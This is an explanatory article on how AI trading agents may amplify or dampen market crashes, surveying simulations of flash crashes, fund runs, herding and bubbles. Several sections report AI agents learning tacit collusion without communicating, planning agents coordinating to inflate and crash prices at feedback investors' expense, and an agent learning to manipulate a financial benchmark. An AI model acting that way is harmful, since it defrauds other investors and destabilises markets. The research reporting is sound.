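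Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market in a single stock worth $100 a share and filled it with agents that bought and sold at the recorded rates. Each agent managed 300 shares for one small investor and made a decision every four minutes, which is how long a published trading agent had taken to reason through a trade. An agent that decided to sell usually sold everything in a single order. Other traders bought whenever the price was below $100, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar below it. As volatility rose, each order moved the price more, up to five times as much as in calm conditions.

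To imitate the 2010 flash crash, a large seller in the simulation sold 220,000 shares over five minutes, or about 733 a second. Buyers took 80 shares a second for each dollar the price was below value, so the price had to fall about $9.20 below value before they bought shares as fast as the seller sold them. Without AI agents, the market fell by 9.2% and recovered within minutes. With 400 agents that behaved like the DeepSeek model, it fell by 17.3% on average over 50 runs, even though there was no attacker or false news. At $17.30 below value, buyers were taking almost 1,400 shares a second, so the agents must have been selling nearly as fast as the large seller.

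The effect depended heavily on the model. With 400 agents based on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which sometimes bought after a fall, the drop was 10.8%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which never traded on price changes alone, it stayed at 9.2%. Dividing each fall by 9.2% gives multipliers of about 1.9, 1.2 and 1, which correspond to average *k* values of about 0.5, 0.15 and zero.

The simulated share was thinly traded, and the 400 agents together held more than half as many shares as the large seller sold. The same effect in a deeper market would require more agents. The 17.3% figure is based on only nine recorded answers for each market situation, though redrawing those answers at random mostly gave falls between 15.8% and 18.1%.

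For Kohli, a company could change the selling rule and the AI model independently. Here the selling rule was part of the model's own behavior, so everyone who chose that model adopted the rule too. An owner who tested the agent only in calm markets, or only with a profitable position, could easily have missed it.

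## How agents that anticipate each other cause runs and collusion

A fixed selling rule acts only after the price has fallen. An agent that anticipates other traders may sell sooner, because early sellers get better prices. If enough agents expect each other to do this, they can cause a sound fund to fail, even without a shared error or automatic rule. Anticipation can also lead agents to compete less. Traders who meet repeatedly may learn to trade less aggressively, which raises their profits and makes the market less liquid.

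### A run in which nobody makes a mistake

A mutual fund pools investors' money and buys back, or redeems, their shares on request. Suppose ten people each have $100 in a fund. Anyone who redeems today gets $100, but the fund must sell assets quickly to pay them, and it gives up $125 of assets for every $100 it raises. Whatever is left earns 10%, and the investors who stayed share it equally. Four of the ten never check their accounts, so only six decide whether to redeem.

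| Other investors who leave | Payoff for leaving | Payoff for staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $110.00 |
| 1 | $100 | $106.94 |
| 2 | $100 | $103.13 |
| 3 | $100 | $98.21 |
| 4 | $100 | $91.67 |
| 5 | $100 | $82.50 |

If three leave, for example, the fund uses up $375 of its assets. The other $625 grows to $687.50, which gives the seven remaining investors $98.21 each. With *N* investors, *W* leavers and a return of *r*, staying pays

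$100 × (1 + *r*) × (*N* − 1.25*W*)/(*N* − *W*).

An investor who expects no more than two others to leave should stay, and one who expects three or more to leave should also leave. The game therefore has two stable outcomes. If all six stay, each gets $110, and anyone who left alone would get only $100. If all six leave, each gets $100, and anyone who stayed alone would get $82.50. The second outcome is a run, which leaves the four inattentive investors with $68.75 each, although the fund's assets were sound and each active investor made the best choice available.

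Economists call this strategic complementarity, which means that an action becomes more rewarding when more people take it. Here it comes entirely from the cost of selling in a hurry. If the fund could sell at full value, staying would pay $110 whatever the others did. The order book in 2010 created a similar incentive, since the first sellers took the best remaining buy orders and later sellers had to accept worse ones.

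### AI agents in a fund run

*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) puts AI agents into a larger version of this game, with 30 active investors out of 50 and the same cost of quick sales. It varies the fund's return from a loss of 20% to a gain of 100%. In theory, everyone should leave if the return is negative and stay if it is at least a little over 50%. Between those levels, both outcomes are stable.

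The study compared two kinds of agent. The first used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, and kept updating its estimates of what staying and leaving paid under each condition. These agents played 500,000 rounds, choosing at random early on and then less and less often. The second kind ran on DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each of these agents read one description of the game and chose once, with no practice.

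| Condition | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Known, certain return | All leave below about 11.6%, all stay above it | Split wherever both outcomes are stable |
| Same average return, but a chance of losing everything | All leave even at many average returns above 50% | Almost no change |
| Slightly different private estimates of the return | Close to theory if the estimates are precise, too many leave if they are rough | Close to theory |

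When the return was known, the learning agents behaved predictably but switched abruptly. Every active investor would leave a fund about to earn 11% but stay in one about to earn 12%. An agent that expects each of the others to leave with 50% probability would also switch between these two returns.

The language-model agents disagreed even though they all ran the same model on the same instructions. With a return of 10%, an agent should stay if no more than 13 of the other 29 leave. In their written reasoning, the agents put the break-even point at 13.6 on average, close to the correct value of 13.3, so they understood the payoffs. They disagreed about what the others would do. Some stayed because they expected everyone to choose the outcome that was best for all. Others left because they assumed even odds, expected the others to be cautious, or considered only the worst case.

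This complicates the evidence that copies of a model make the same mistakes, which comes mostly from questions with a right answer. In a run, the right choice depends on what others choose, so similarity on factual questions may be a poor guide to how agents would behave. Even if agents split between leaving and staying, the fund is not necessarily safe. In the small fund, three departures are enough to make everyone who stayed regret it, and in a real fund those who stayed could leave the next day. The language-model agents had only one turn, so the experiment could not show whether a partial exit would grow into a full one.

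### How a few losses teach agents to run

The learning agents' worst errors came when the fund could fail. If the fund doubles investors' money four times in five and otherwise loses everything, staying pays $1.60 on average for each dollar, while leaving pays $1. Even if all 29 others left, staying would pay about $1.05 on average, so leaving is a mistake whatever the others do.

Each time an agent stays, its new estimate is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest payoff. One failure lowers an estimate of $1.60 to $1.44, and five in a row lower it to $0.94. The chance that any particular five rounds all end in failure is about 1 in 3,000, but these agents play hundreds of thousands of rounds. Once the estimate is below $1, the agent leaves and no longer finds out what staying would have paid. It can correct the error only when it stays at random, which happens less often as training goes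 on.

Psychologists call this pattern the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. It spreads in a fund because a failure simultaneously hits every agent that stayed, and each agent that then leaves lowers the payoff for the rest. Anand and colleagues found that slower learning delayed the mass exit but did not remove its cause. Smaller losses helped more. When agents recovered 75 cents on the dollar in a failure and the average return stayed the same, they no longer left in conditions where staying was always better.

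### Why better information can make a run more sudden

In the last set of experiments, each agent received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the return. The language-model agents now used the same method, which was to leave if the estimate fell below some cutoff and assume that the others would do the same. Economists call this a global game, and the theory gives a single cutoff, here a return of about 14.4%. In one run with a true return of 10%, 16 agents left and 14 stayed, a loose match to the 21 or 22 departures the theory predicts.

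Danielsson and Uthemann base their argument about AI and financial crises on a global game. One of their reasons is that AI processes information better, which can make the shift from calm to crisis more abrupt. The cutoff of 14.4% shows how, because bad news that lowers a fund's expected return from 18% to 12% takes it below the cutoff.

| Accuracy of each agent's estimate | Share leaving at 18% | Share leaving at 12% |
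|---|---|---|
| Within 10 percentage points | 32% | 62% |
| Within 2 percentage points | 0% | 100% |

When agents' estimates are rough, some leave too early and others stay too long, so the outflow grows gradually. Agents with precise estimates all stay until the return is near the cutoff, then leave together. At 18%, the better-informed agents spare the fund a needless outflow, but a supervisor who saw only those calm days could easily conclude that the fund had become safer.

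Common data, another of their reasons, can also cause a false alarm. If every agent relied on a source that was 6 percentage points too low, a fund about to earn 18% would look like one about to earn 12%, and agents using the same cutoff would withdraw all its money. The faster they withdrew, the less time there would be for the source to correct the error or for a central bank to lend.

Danielsson and Uthemann treat AI as a rational agent that maximises its payoff. The language-model agents in *Ex Machina* came fairly close to that description, but the learning agents pulled their money out of funds that any rational investor would have kept. A market full of such learners could suffer runs that the theory rules out.

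### How agents learn not to compete

In tacit collusion, competitors hold back without any agreement because each has learned that competing harder brings retaliation. In an early experiment on AI pricing, published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs reliably learned to keep prices above the competitive level. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2023) explains that the programs did this by learning to punish a rival that cut its price.

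Traders can collude as well, by trading less on what they know. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| What the traders do | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 | $106.67 | $11,111 |
| Both hold back | 2,500 | $105.00 | $12,500 |
| One breaks ranks | 3,750 and 2,500 | $106.25 | $14,063 and $9,375 |

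A trader who stops holding back gains $1,563 once. If the other trader responds by competing for the next two rounds, the first loses $2,778 compared with holding back, which is more than the gain. Neither trader needs to see the other's orders, because a price of $106.25 instead of $105 shows that somebody bought too much. Economists call responding to the price in this way a price-trigger strategy.

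Dou and colleagues tested whether programs would find such strategies on their own. Their simulated market had several informed speculators, played by Q-learning programs, as well as random noise traders, a long-term investor and a market maker. The programs could not communicate, and the only market history they used was the previous price. They still earned more than competing traders would have, "without agreement, communication, or intent" in the words of the study's 2025 version.

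They did so in two ways. When there was little random trading, prices clearly showed when a speculator had bought too much, and the programs learned price-trigger strategies. When there was a lot, prices showed too little for such strategies, but a program learned to avoid large orders after one lost money through bad luck, much as the fund investors learned to leave after one bad run of failures. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Neither mechanism worked at levels of random trading in between, according to Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*.

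Price triggers work only if there are few speculators and prices do not already reflect most of what those speculators know. Shared timidity lasts only while everyone uses similarly flawed programs, because a trader with a better program could make money by trading more.

Collusion of this kind makes the market less accurate, but it is not itself a crash. In the two-trader example, the price stops $5 short of the true value instead of $3.33 short. The simulated markets also became less liquid, which is more relevant to flash crashes.

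### How speculators can build a bubble and break it

The programs in that study reacted to past results. In newer work, the same three researchers used programs that also plan, estimating how a trade today will change tomorrow's market. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with a few informed speculators, "positive-feedback investors" who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, and arbitrageurs who trade against wrong prices but have limited money.

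An example with invented numbers shows how the speculators can profit. A share is worth $100 throughout, and each 1,000 shares of net buying raises the price by $1. Feedback investors buy 1,000 shares for every dollar the price rose in the previous round and sell 1,000 for every dollar it fell. Arbitrageurs can afford to sell only 1,000 shares a round while the share is overpriced. Two speculators buy 2,500 shares each in the first round and sell them in the third.

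| Round | Speculators | Feedback investors | Arbitrageurs | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 5,000 | – | – | $105 |
| 2 | – | Buy 5,000 | Sell 1,000 | $109 |
| 3 | Sell 5,000 | Buy 4,000 | Sell 1,000 | $107 |
| 4 | – | Sell 2,000 | Sell 1,000 | $104 |
| 5 | – | Sell 3,000 | Sell 1,000 | $100 |
| 6 | – | Sell 4,000 | – | $96 |

The speculators buy at $105 and sell at $107, for a profit of $10,000. The feedback investors lose $81,000. Each drop makes them sell more, so the fall speeds up after the speculators have left and pushes the price below its true value. The fall ends when the feedback investors have no shares left to sell.

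A program that judges each trade by its immediate result would count buying a $100 share for $105 as a mistake. The purchase is profitable only because of what the feedback investors will do two rounds later, so the speculators have to plan ahead. They also have to coordinate, because one speculator following this plan alone with 2,500 shares would buy at $102.50, sell at $102 and lose money. Even together, they need strong feedback trading. If the feedback investors bought only 500 shares for each dollar of the rise, the two speculators would have to sell at a loss, at $101.25.

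Coordinating on such a plan is harder than holding back. Dou identifies two obstacles. When the bubble is large, a speculator no longer has an incentive to stick to the plan, presumably because it would earn more by selling before its partners. When no large bubble forms, the others have few ways to punish a defector. In simulation, the planning programs overcame both problems without communicating, by using a more elaborate price trigger. Where feedback trading was strong, they settled on strategies that made prices much more fragile.

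In Goldstein's account of the results, the scheme starts when the share's true value rises. The speculators push the price up further than the news justifies and then sell until it returns to the true value, a fall that Goldstein's slides call a "crash-like reversal". The scheme also works in reverse, with speculators selling together to create a "negative bubble", a price far below the true value, and then buying back cheaply. On a price chart, that would look much like a flash crash, but the fall would come from a strategy the programs had learned and would not need a large outside sale like the one that triggered the crash of 2010.

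### How much of this would happen in a real market

Learning agents need a lot of practice. The 500,000 rounds in *Ex Machina* would take about 2,000 years at one round per trading day, or about a month of stock-market sessions at one per second. Learned collusion is therefore more plausible among high-speed traders than among investors who make decisions once a day. A firm could train its agents in a simulator, but it would have to guess how rivals' agents behave, and a strategy that relies on the simulated rivals' behavior could fail against the real ones.

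Goldstein argues that experiments on AI agents carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, since programs do not detect whether they are in a laboratory. This is fair as a point about the programs themselves, but what a learning program does also depends on the market it learned in. Learning is much easier in a simulation with fixed rules and the same few rivals for hundreds of thousands of rounds than on a real exchange. The argument is weaker still for language models. In *Ex Machina*, R1 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the problem was a global game, and the agents then followed the textbook solution. Real funds don't come with a problem description that an agent could recognise as a textbook exercise.

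Small changes in wording also affected the agents' choices. When Anand and colleagues replaced the fund with an abstract choice between Action A and Action B, fewer agents chose the equivalent of leaving. They suspect that mentioning money makes models more cautious because of their training on human feedback. They tested only one language model, released in 2025, so newer models might split differently or not at all.

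Larger numbers of agents may make coordination harder. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) tests agents with a more advanced learning method in a market calibrated to realistic conditions. The agents learned roughly the right strategy, but when many of them traded at once, they disturbed each other's learning and earned less than fully informed rational traders would. This fits the finding that collusion requires the number of speculators to be small. It is somewhat reassuring for large, crowded markets, but much less so for a thinly traded share or a small cryptocurrency.

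However, agents may not always need long practice to collude. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that pricing agents built on language models also learned to collude in a repeated game. Unlike a Q-learning program, such agents start with general knowledge about prices and rivals.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Dou and colleagues cite a study by Assad and others, which found that using AI to set real product prices can lead to collusion and higher prices. Goldstein notes that researchers cannot test the trading results directly in financial markets because they have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Dou told Knowledge at Wharton in 2023 that Wall Street had not yet had a scandal over AI collusion. That is weak reassurance, since collusion without messages or meetings would leave little for investigators to find.

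Officials have raised the possibility that trading agents could learn to destabilize markets, but they have not claimed to have seen it happen. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that agents based on neural networks might learn to amplify shocks, but called these concerns speculative, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* Gizmodo reported that the committee has also warned that trading bots could learn that volatility is profitable and try to cause it.

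Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, raises the more general concern that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. The feedback investors in the Wharton model are in that position, because their rule is easy to learn and they never work out what the speculators are doing. Real investors might change their behaviour after a few losses, which would make the scheme less profitable. Goldstein expects people to keep trading alongside AI, because they have sources of information that algorithms lack.

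### Whether learned manipulation is misuse

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports a 2022 experiment by Shearer and colleagues in which an agent trained only to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published figure that other traders rely on. Nobody had told the agent to mislead anyone, so this is closer to an accident than to misuse, although "accident" is an imperfect term because the behaviour reliably makes money for the agent's owner.

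The Wharton speculators fit the definition of an interaction failure better than the single agent in Shearer's experiment. That agent could manipulate the benchmark by itself, so a careful test of it could reveal the problem. The bubble scheme takes several agents, and in the example above, a lone speculator loses money on it. A firm that tested its program without similar rivals might therefore never see the program attempt the scheme.

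Whether a case counts as misuse can depend on what the owner knows. A firm whose program happens to learn manipulation has not misused it, but if the firm then studies the trades, understands where the profit comes from and leaves the program running, it has chosen the harm. The difficult cases lie in between, where a firm avoids looking closely because the results are good. Hall would hold the trading manager responsible, because a manager who picks a highly complex program over a simpler one has made a deliberate choice and must answer for any problem the extra complexity causes.

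The law on collusion has a similar gap. Regulators have traditionally looked for communication or intent, on the theory that people can rarely sustain collusion without them, and Goldstein argues that this approach may have to change for algorithms. The economist Joseph Harrington has discussed defining collusion by the conduct itself, as high prices kept in place by a scheme of rewards and punishments. Such a rule could cover the price-trigger strategies, but it would miss the timid programs, which punish nobody and have only learned the same mistaken lesson from the same kind of market.

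## When AI traders steady a market

AI agents can also make a crash smaller. A trader who correctly judges that a share is worth $100 will buy it at $95 and sell it at $105, and both trades push the price back towards $100. In Wang and Saxena's simulation of the 2010 crash, the price fell about $9.20 before such buyers could absorb the large sale. Twice as many would have limited the fall to about $4.60.

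Extra buyers can overcorrect if they all respond to the same price at once. Suppose a share is $10 too cheap. If their combined orders close half the gap each round, the error shrinks to $5, then $2.50. If there are enough buyers to move the price by one and a half times the gap, it ends up $5 too high, then $2.50 too low, and still settles. If they move it by two and a half times the gap, the error grows from $10 to $15 to $22.50.

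Traders must also know roughly what the share is worth, act on that knowledge when the price is moving the other way, and have money left to spend. Ross and colleagues found that well-informed AI traders improved pricing, but other experiments relax one or more of these conditions.

### A test of herding

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee examined whether AI agents trade on what they know or follow the crowd. They copied an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 professionals from financial institutions in London.

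An asset starts at a price of 50 and will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. Eight traders act in random order, each buying one unit, selling one or passing, and a market maker resets the price after each turn. Traders say in advance what they would do for each colour. A trader who would buy in both cases is ignoring the signal, which counts as herding if most earlier trades were purchases and contrarian trading if most were sales.

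In one version, everyone knows that there is news. The price already reflects what earlier trades revealed, so traders always do best to follow their signal. In another, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance of any news and moves the price cautiously. Traders with a signal know there is news, so they can learn more from earlier trades than the price reflects. After two purchases in a row, the price is only 58, but a trader with a bad signal should value the asset at 69, so the profitable choice is to herd and buy anyway.

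Hansen and Lee gave the task to 32 simulated participants, in four sessions of eight, and averaged the results across four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Nobody knows exactly how often the professionals herded, so Hansen and Lee (2026) estimated the rate by simulation in a revised version of the study.

| Share of decisions | People, known news | AI, known news | People, uncertain news | AI, uncertain news |
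|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal ("rational") | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one colour, pass on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Herd | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Trade against the crowd | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Same trade either way, no crowd to follow | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Pass either way | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Do the opposite of the signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

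The agents never herded, and the professionals rarely did. A larger difference was that people often declined to trade. The models also varied widely, which the averages don't show. When the news was known, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 37%.

The agents' written reasoning shows why they did not herd. In one session with uncertain news, four purchases and one sale had brought the price to 62. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, so it planned to buy on white and sell on blue. It avoided herding because it based those values on its signal alone and overlooked what the other traders knew. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, and the agent should have bought on either signal.

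The same oversight produced the contrarian trades. In the version with known news, one agent bought despite a bad signal after the price had fallen to 15.52, reasoning that the asset was still worth 30 when the correct value was about 7. Agents like this would help in a flash crash, because they keep buying while others panic, but they would also resist a fall that the news justified.

### When the agents did herd

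A firm would probably tune its trading agents for profit. To simulate this, Hansen and Lee told the agents whenever herding was the better choice. When the news was uncertain, agents given this guidance herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Hansen and Lee caution that guidance this precise would be hard to provide outside a laboratory.

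They also simulated longer markets of 100 trading rounds 1,000 times, using the choices they had recorded. In the median run, the guided agents brought the price to its true value faster than people or unguided agents did. But their average error never reached zero, because in a few runs the early signals were wrong and later traders followed them. Two signals in a row are both wrong 9% of the time. By the last round, the error was 0.13 or less in three-quarters of runs, but in the worst run it was 99.99, nearly the maximum for a price between 0 and 100. A market like this would do very well in most tests but occasionally fail completely.

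Swapping the signals' colours also caused trouble. The agents followed their signals in 98.5% of decisions when green meant good news and red meant bad, but in only 50.8% when the colours were swapped. With the swapped colours, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong and Llama 3 began to herd. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four, handled both schemes, so newer models may not have this weakness. It would matter in a crisis, when familiar signals are likely to change meaning.

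### The bubble experiment

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a market design that has produced bubbles among human traders since the 1980s. Twenty traders each start with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% a round. Each round, a share pays either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, which averages 0.7. After 30 rounds, each share converts into 14 units of cash. Because 0.7 is 5% of 14, a share bought at 14 earns as much as cash on average, so its true value is 14 throughout.

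In 19 markets of human traders, the average price was typically about 21 away from the asset's value of 14. In markets of copies of one model, the typical gap was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 for GPT-4o. Other models did less well. Grok-2 markets had a modest bubble and crash, with a typical gap of 4.2. The price rose steadily in GPT-3.5 markets and fell well below 14 in Gemini 1.5 Pro markets. Henning and colleagues also ran three markets that mixed all six models. Two stayed near 14, and one had a bubble smaller than people usually produce.

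The agents' final wealth varied less than people's, which Henning and colleagues interpret as a sign that their strategies also varied less. This is plausible but doesn't necessarily follow. When the price is close to 14, shares and cash earn about the same, so even agents with different strategies would end up with similar wealth.

These agents hardly had to estimate the share's value, because their instructions stated the final payment of 14 and warned that anyone who paid more near the end might lose the difference. Some models still fail at this task. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models in a 20-round version and found typical errors ranging from almost zero for DeepSeek V3 to nearly 11 for Llama 3.1 70B. The later Llama 3.3 70B had an error of only about 0.2. A firm therefore can't assume that an agent will keep trading calmly after its model is changed, even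 to another in the same family.

Across models, Ouyang and Sui's agents expected recent price rises to continue and acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. Bubbles became smaller with instructions designed to suppress such habits and larger with instructions designed to strengthen them.

### When knowing the value does not pay

In the bubble experiment, a patient trader eventually collects 14 for each share whatever the others believe. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied a market without that guarantee. Six agents forecast the price over 50 rounds, and the forecasts themselves set it:

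price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05.

If everyone forecasts the true value of 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is about 193, so even a wild forecast nearly comes true. A single agent that forecasts 60 while the rest forecast 200 lowers the price only to about 171. It earns nothing that round, because agents are paid for accuracy and only for forecasts within 7 of the price.

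Three of 15 models kept the price at or very near 60 when they traded only with copies of themselves. Five produced bubbles, though one did so in only some runs. The other seven avoided bubbles but mostly made biased forecasts. Saxena and colleagues then built a market from six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own. About half of its 50 runs had a bubble, defined as a price above 300 for at least three rounds. Some bubbles began after 25 fairly calm rounds.

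Saxena and colleagues put one of the steadier models, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini, among five agents running the bubble-prone Qwen3-14B. Each began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict the other agents' forecasts. It earned an average of 536 a round, against 320 for GPT-5 Mini, but it made the price swings sharper, while GPT-5 Mini dampened them. Competition would favour Gemini 3 Flash because it is more profitable, even though it is worse for the market.

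This is a hard test in one respect, since real investors can profit by buying an underpriced share and waiting. But a fund with impatient clients or borrowed money may have to sell before the price recovers, even if it is right about the share's value.

### Agents that follow instructions at a loss

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulates a stock market with a full order book and gives agents roles such as value investor, momentum trader and market maker. A few sentences of instructions were enough to define each role, and the agents kept to their roles even when doing so lost money. Lopez-Lira concludes that language models aim to follow their instructions accurately and don't inherently try to maximise profit.

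To map their behaviour, Lopez-Lira varied the share price from 0.1 to 3.5 times its true value. Value investors tended to buy when the share was cheap and sell when it was expensive. Momentum traders relied less on value and more on recent price trends. The same model could therefore steady a market or destabilise it, depending on a short prompt that outsiders cannot see.

AI agents that reliably follow instructions could help in a crash. In the 2010 flash crash, many firms that supplied buy orders withdrew to protect themselves, whereas an agent told to keep quoting prices might stay. But its owner would bear the losses and could switch it off, and an agent told to trade on momentum would sell just as persistently. Lopez-Lira also warns that agents with similar models or prompts could respond alike and amplify instability.

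Instructions don't always have this much influence. When Hansen and Lee asked their agents to play a robo-adviser, or a human driven partly by greed and fear, the agents' choices barely changed. A likely reason is that Lopez-Lira's instructions contained a trading strategy, while most of Hansen and Lee's described a personality and left the agent to work out what to do.

### Why the experiments disagree

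The reassuring and alarming results come from markets that differ in what the agents know and who is there to trade with them.

| Experiment | What agents knew about value | Who took the other side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | A private signal, right 70% of the time | A market maker that never withdrew | No herding without special guidance or confusing colours |
| Henning and colleagues | The exact value | Other agents with plenty of cash | Small bubbles or none |
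| Saxena and colleagues | Enough to calculate it, but no reward for using it | Nobody, because forecasts set the price | Bubbles in about half of mixed markets |
| Ross and colleagues, neutral commentary | The value, with slight noise | A market maker | Smaller errors with more AI traders |
| Ross and colleagues, false commentary | The same, plus instructions to use a lower figure | A market maker | Errors five to seven times those of random traders |
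| Simulated 2010 crash, DeepSeek-based agents | Recent price moves and their own gains or losses | A limited flow of buyers | A fall of 17.3% instead of 9.2% |

Knowing what a share is worth seems to matter most. An agent that knows a share will pay 14 has a reason to buy at 10, whatever the trend, but an agent that sees only a falling price lacks that reason. This might explain why Ouyang and Sui's agents tended to keep shares that had lost value, while the DeepSeek-based agents sold theirs after a sharp fall. The two studies also used different models and instructions, so comparing them can't show whether this knowledge caused the difference.

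Real traders seldom know the value so precisely, especially in a crash. On 6 May 2010, experienced firms could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. An AI agent could compare more sources in the time available, but that would not help if every source carried the same stale or false prices.

Private information protects a market too. Each of Hansen and Lee's traders had a separate signal, so their mistakes tended to cancel out when they ignored the crowd. If all eight had received the same wrong signal, following it would have been rational by the study's definition, but every trader would have made the same mistake. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that AI could increase correlation between traders if firms also use it to interpret the news.

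The experiments in which markets stayed calm also left out the shortage of buyers that made the 2010 crash so severe. Hansen and Lee's participants traded one unit at a time with a market maker that always accepted. In the bubble experiment, the 20 agents started with a total of 2,000 units of cash, more than enough to buy all 80 shares at their combined value of 1,120. Nobody could borrow, so no lender could force a sale. These studies are good evidence that some language models resist bubbles and herding, but they provide little evidence about whether the same models would keep buying through four minutes of forced selling.

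### How agreement can look like calm

A market whose traders all think alike may be calmer for years than one whose traders differ. Suppose a share is worth $100 and its price settles at the average of traders' estimates. In one market, every trader relies on the same source, which is typically wrong by 50 cents. In another, traders split equally between four sources, each typically wrong by $2. If the four sources' errors are unrelated, the average is typically wrong by $1, so on an ordinary day the first market is twice as accurate.

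Then one source fails and reports a value of $80. The price drops to about $80 in the first market but only about $95 in the second. If each source fails on one day in 1,000, the second market has four times as many bad days, each a quarter as severe, so the total error from failures is the same. But a 20% fall sets off automatic selling rules and breaches borrowing limits that a 5% fall would not reach. Over a year of about 250 trading days, the first market has a 78% chance of no failure and the second only 37%, so a supervisor with a year of data would probably rate the first one safer.

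Agreement can also reduce trading. Ouyang and Sui found that their agents, like people, traded more when their forecasts differed more, since a sale needs a buyer who takes a different view. If all the agents suddenly want to sell, the buyers have to come from outside the group. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that agents could amplify volatility under stress if they respond alike to similar prompts, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026).

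### Project Logos

In June 2026 the Bank of England joined Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in a project to help test this concern by observing language-model agents in a simulated financial market. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), these agents will manage portfolios alongside agents that follow fixed rules. Researchers will compare how the two kinds interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to constraints over time.

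According to the *Project Logos* poster, the project also aims to identify what makes agents act alike, examine whether they amplify trouble under stress and uncertainty, and explore ways of changing their behaviour. The partners plan to produce a working prototype and a report, but had published no results by early December 2026.

Running both kinds of manager under the same conditions could help settle whether shared models or shared selling rules do more damage. Results from the simulations by Ross and colleagues and by Saurabh Kohli seem to conflict on this point. The answer may depend on whether buyers in the simulated market can run out of money or withdraw, which the partners have not yet specified. Portfolio managers usually make decisions over days or weeks, so the project may reveal more about slow, shared selling than about a crash that lasts minutes.

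## Which other systems of agents could fail this way

The market crashes that automated trading made worse had up to five conditions in common:

- The agents act on a common quantity, such as a price.
- They respond to each other's effects on that quantity.
- They have something in common, such as a model, a rule or a source of news, so many of them push the same way at once.
- They act faster than people can intervene.
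- They draw on a buffer that can run out, such as the waiting buy orders in a market.

The 2010 flash crash met all five conditions. The checklist fits the quantitative funds' losses of August 2007 less well, because they took place over three days and the managers had time to react. The checklist is based on only a handful of crashes, so a system that meets every condition is only a plausible candidate for this kind of failure. It also omits whether the agents' responses reinforce a change or counteract it, which matters a great deal for electricity.

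| System | Common quantity | Buffer | Possible cascade | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online pricing and shopping | Prices and stock | Goods in stock | Prices spiral, or agents empty the shelves | A real price spiral in 2011; simulated shopping agents |
| Electricity | The power price and the load on the grid | Spare capacity in transformers and power stations | Devices switch on together and overload equipment | Field studies of local peaks; simulations of their size; argument for blackouts |
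| Cloud services | The load on servers | Spare server capacity | Retries keep a service down after the fault has gone | Real overloads of small websites; simulated agents |
| Medical billing | The pile of disputed claims | Reviewers' time and hospitals' cash | Rejections and resubmissions swamp the reviewers | Argument alone |
| Military systems | Each side's view of the threat | Time to decide | Each side's defence provokes a stronger attack | Argument, plus war games that don't test speed |

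The real events in the table involved fairly simple software. Evidence about agents built on language models comes from experiments. Ross and colleagues measured how similar such models' trading decisions are, and they call it an open question whether the same pattern arises outside markets.

### Fifty drivers and one warning

Some of the clearest evidence that it can comes from a traffic game. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of a GPT model choose between two identical roads each day. If *n* of the 50 take a road, the trip takes

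20 + 80 × *n*/50 minutes,

so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence, which warned that many drivers would see the same message and switch. Trips now averaged 95 minutes, because about 96% of the agents avoided the recommended road and crowded onto the other.

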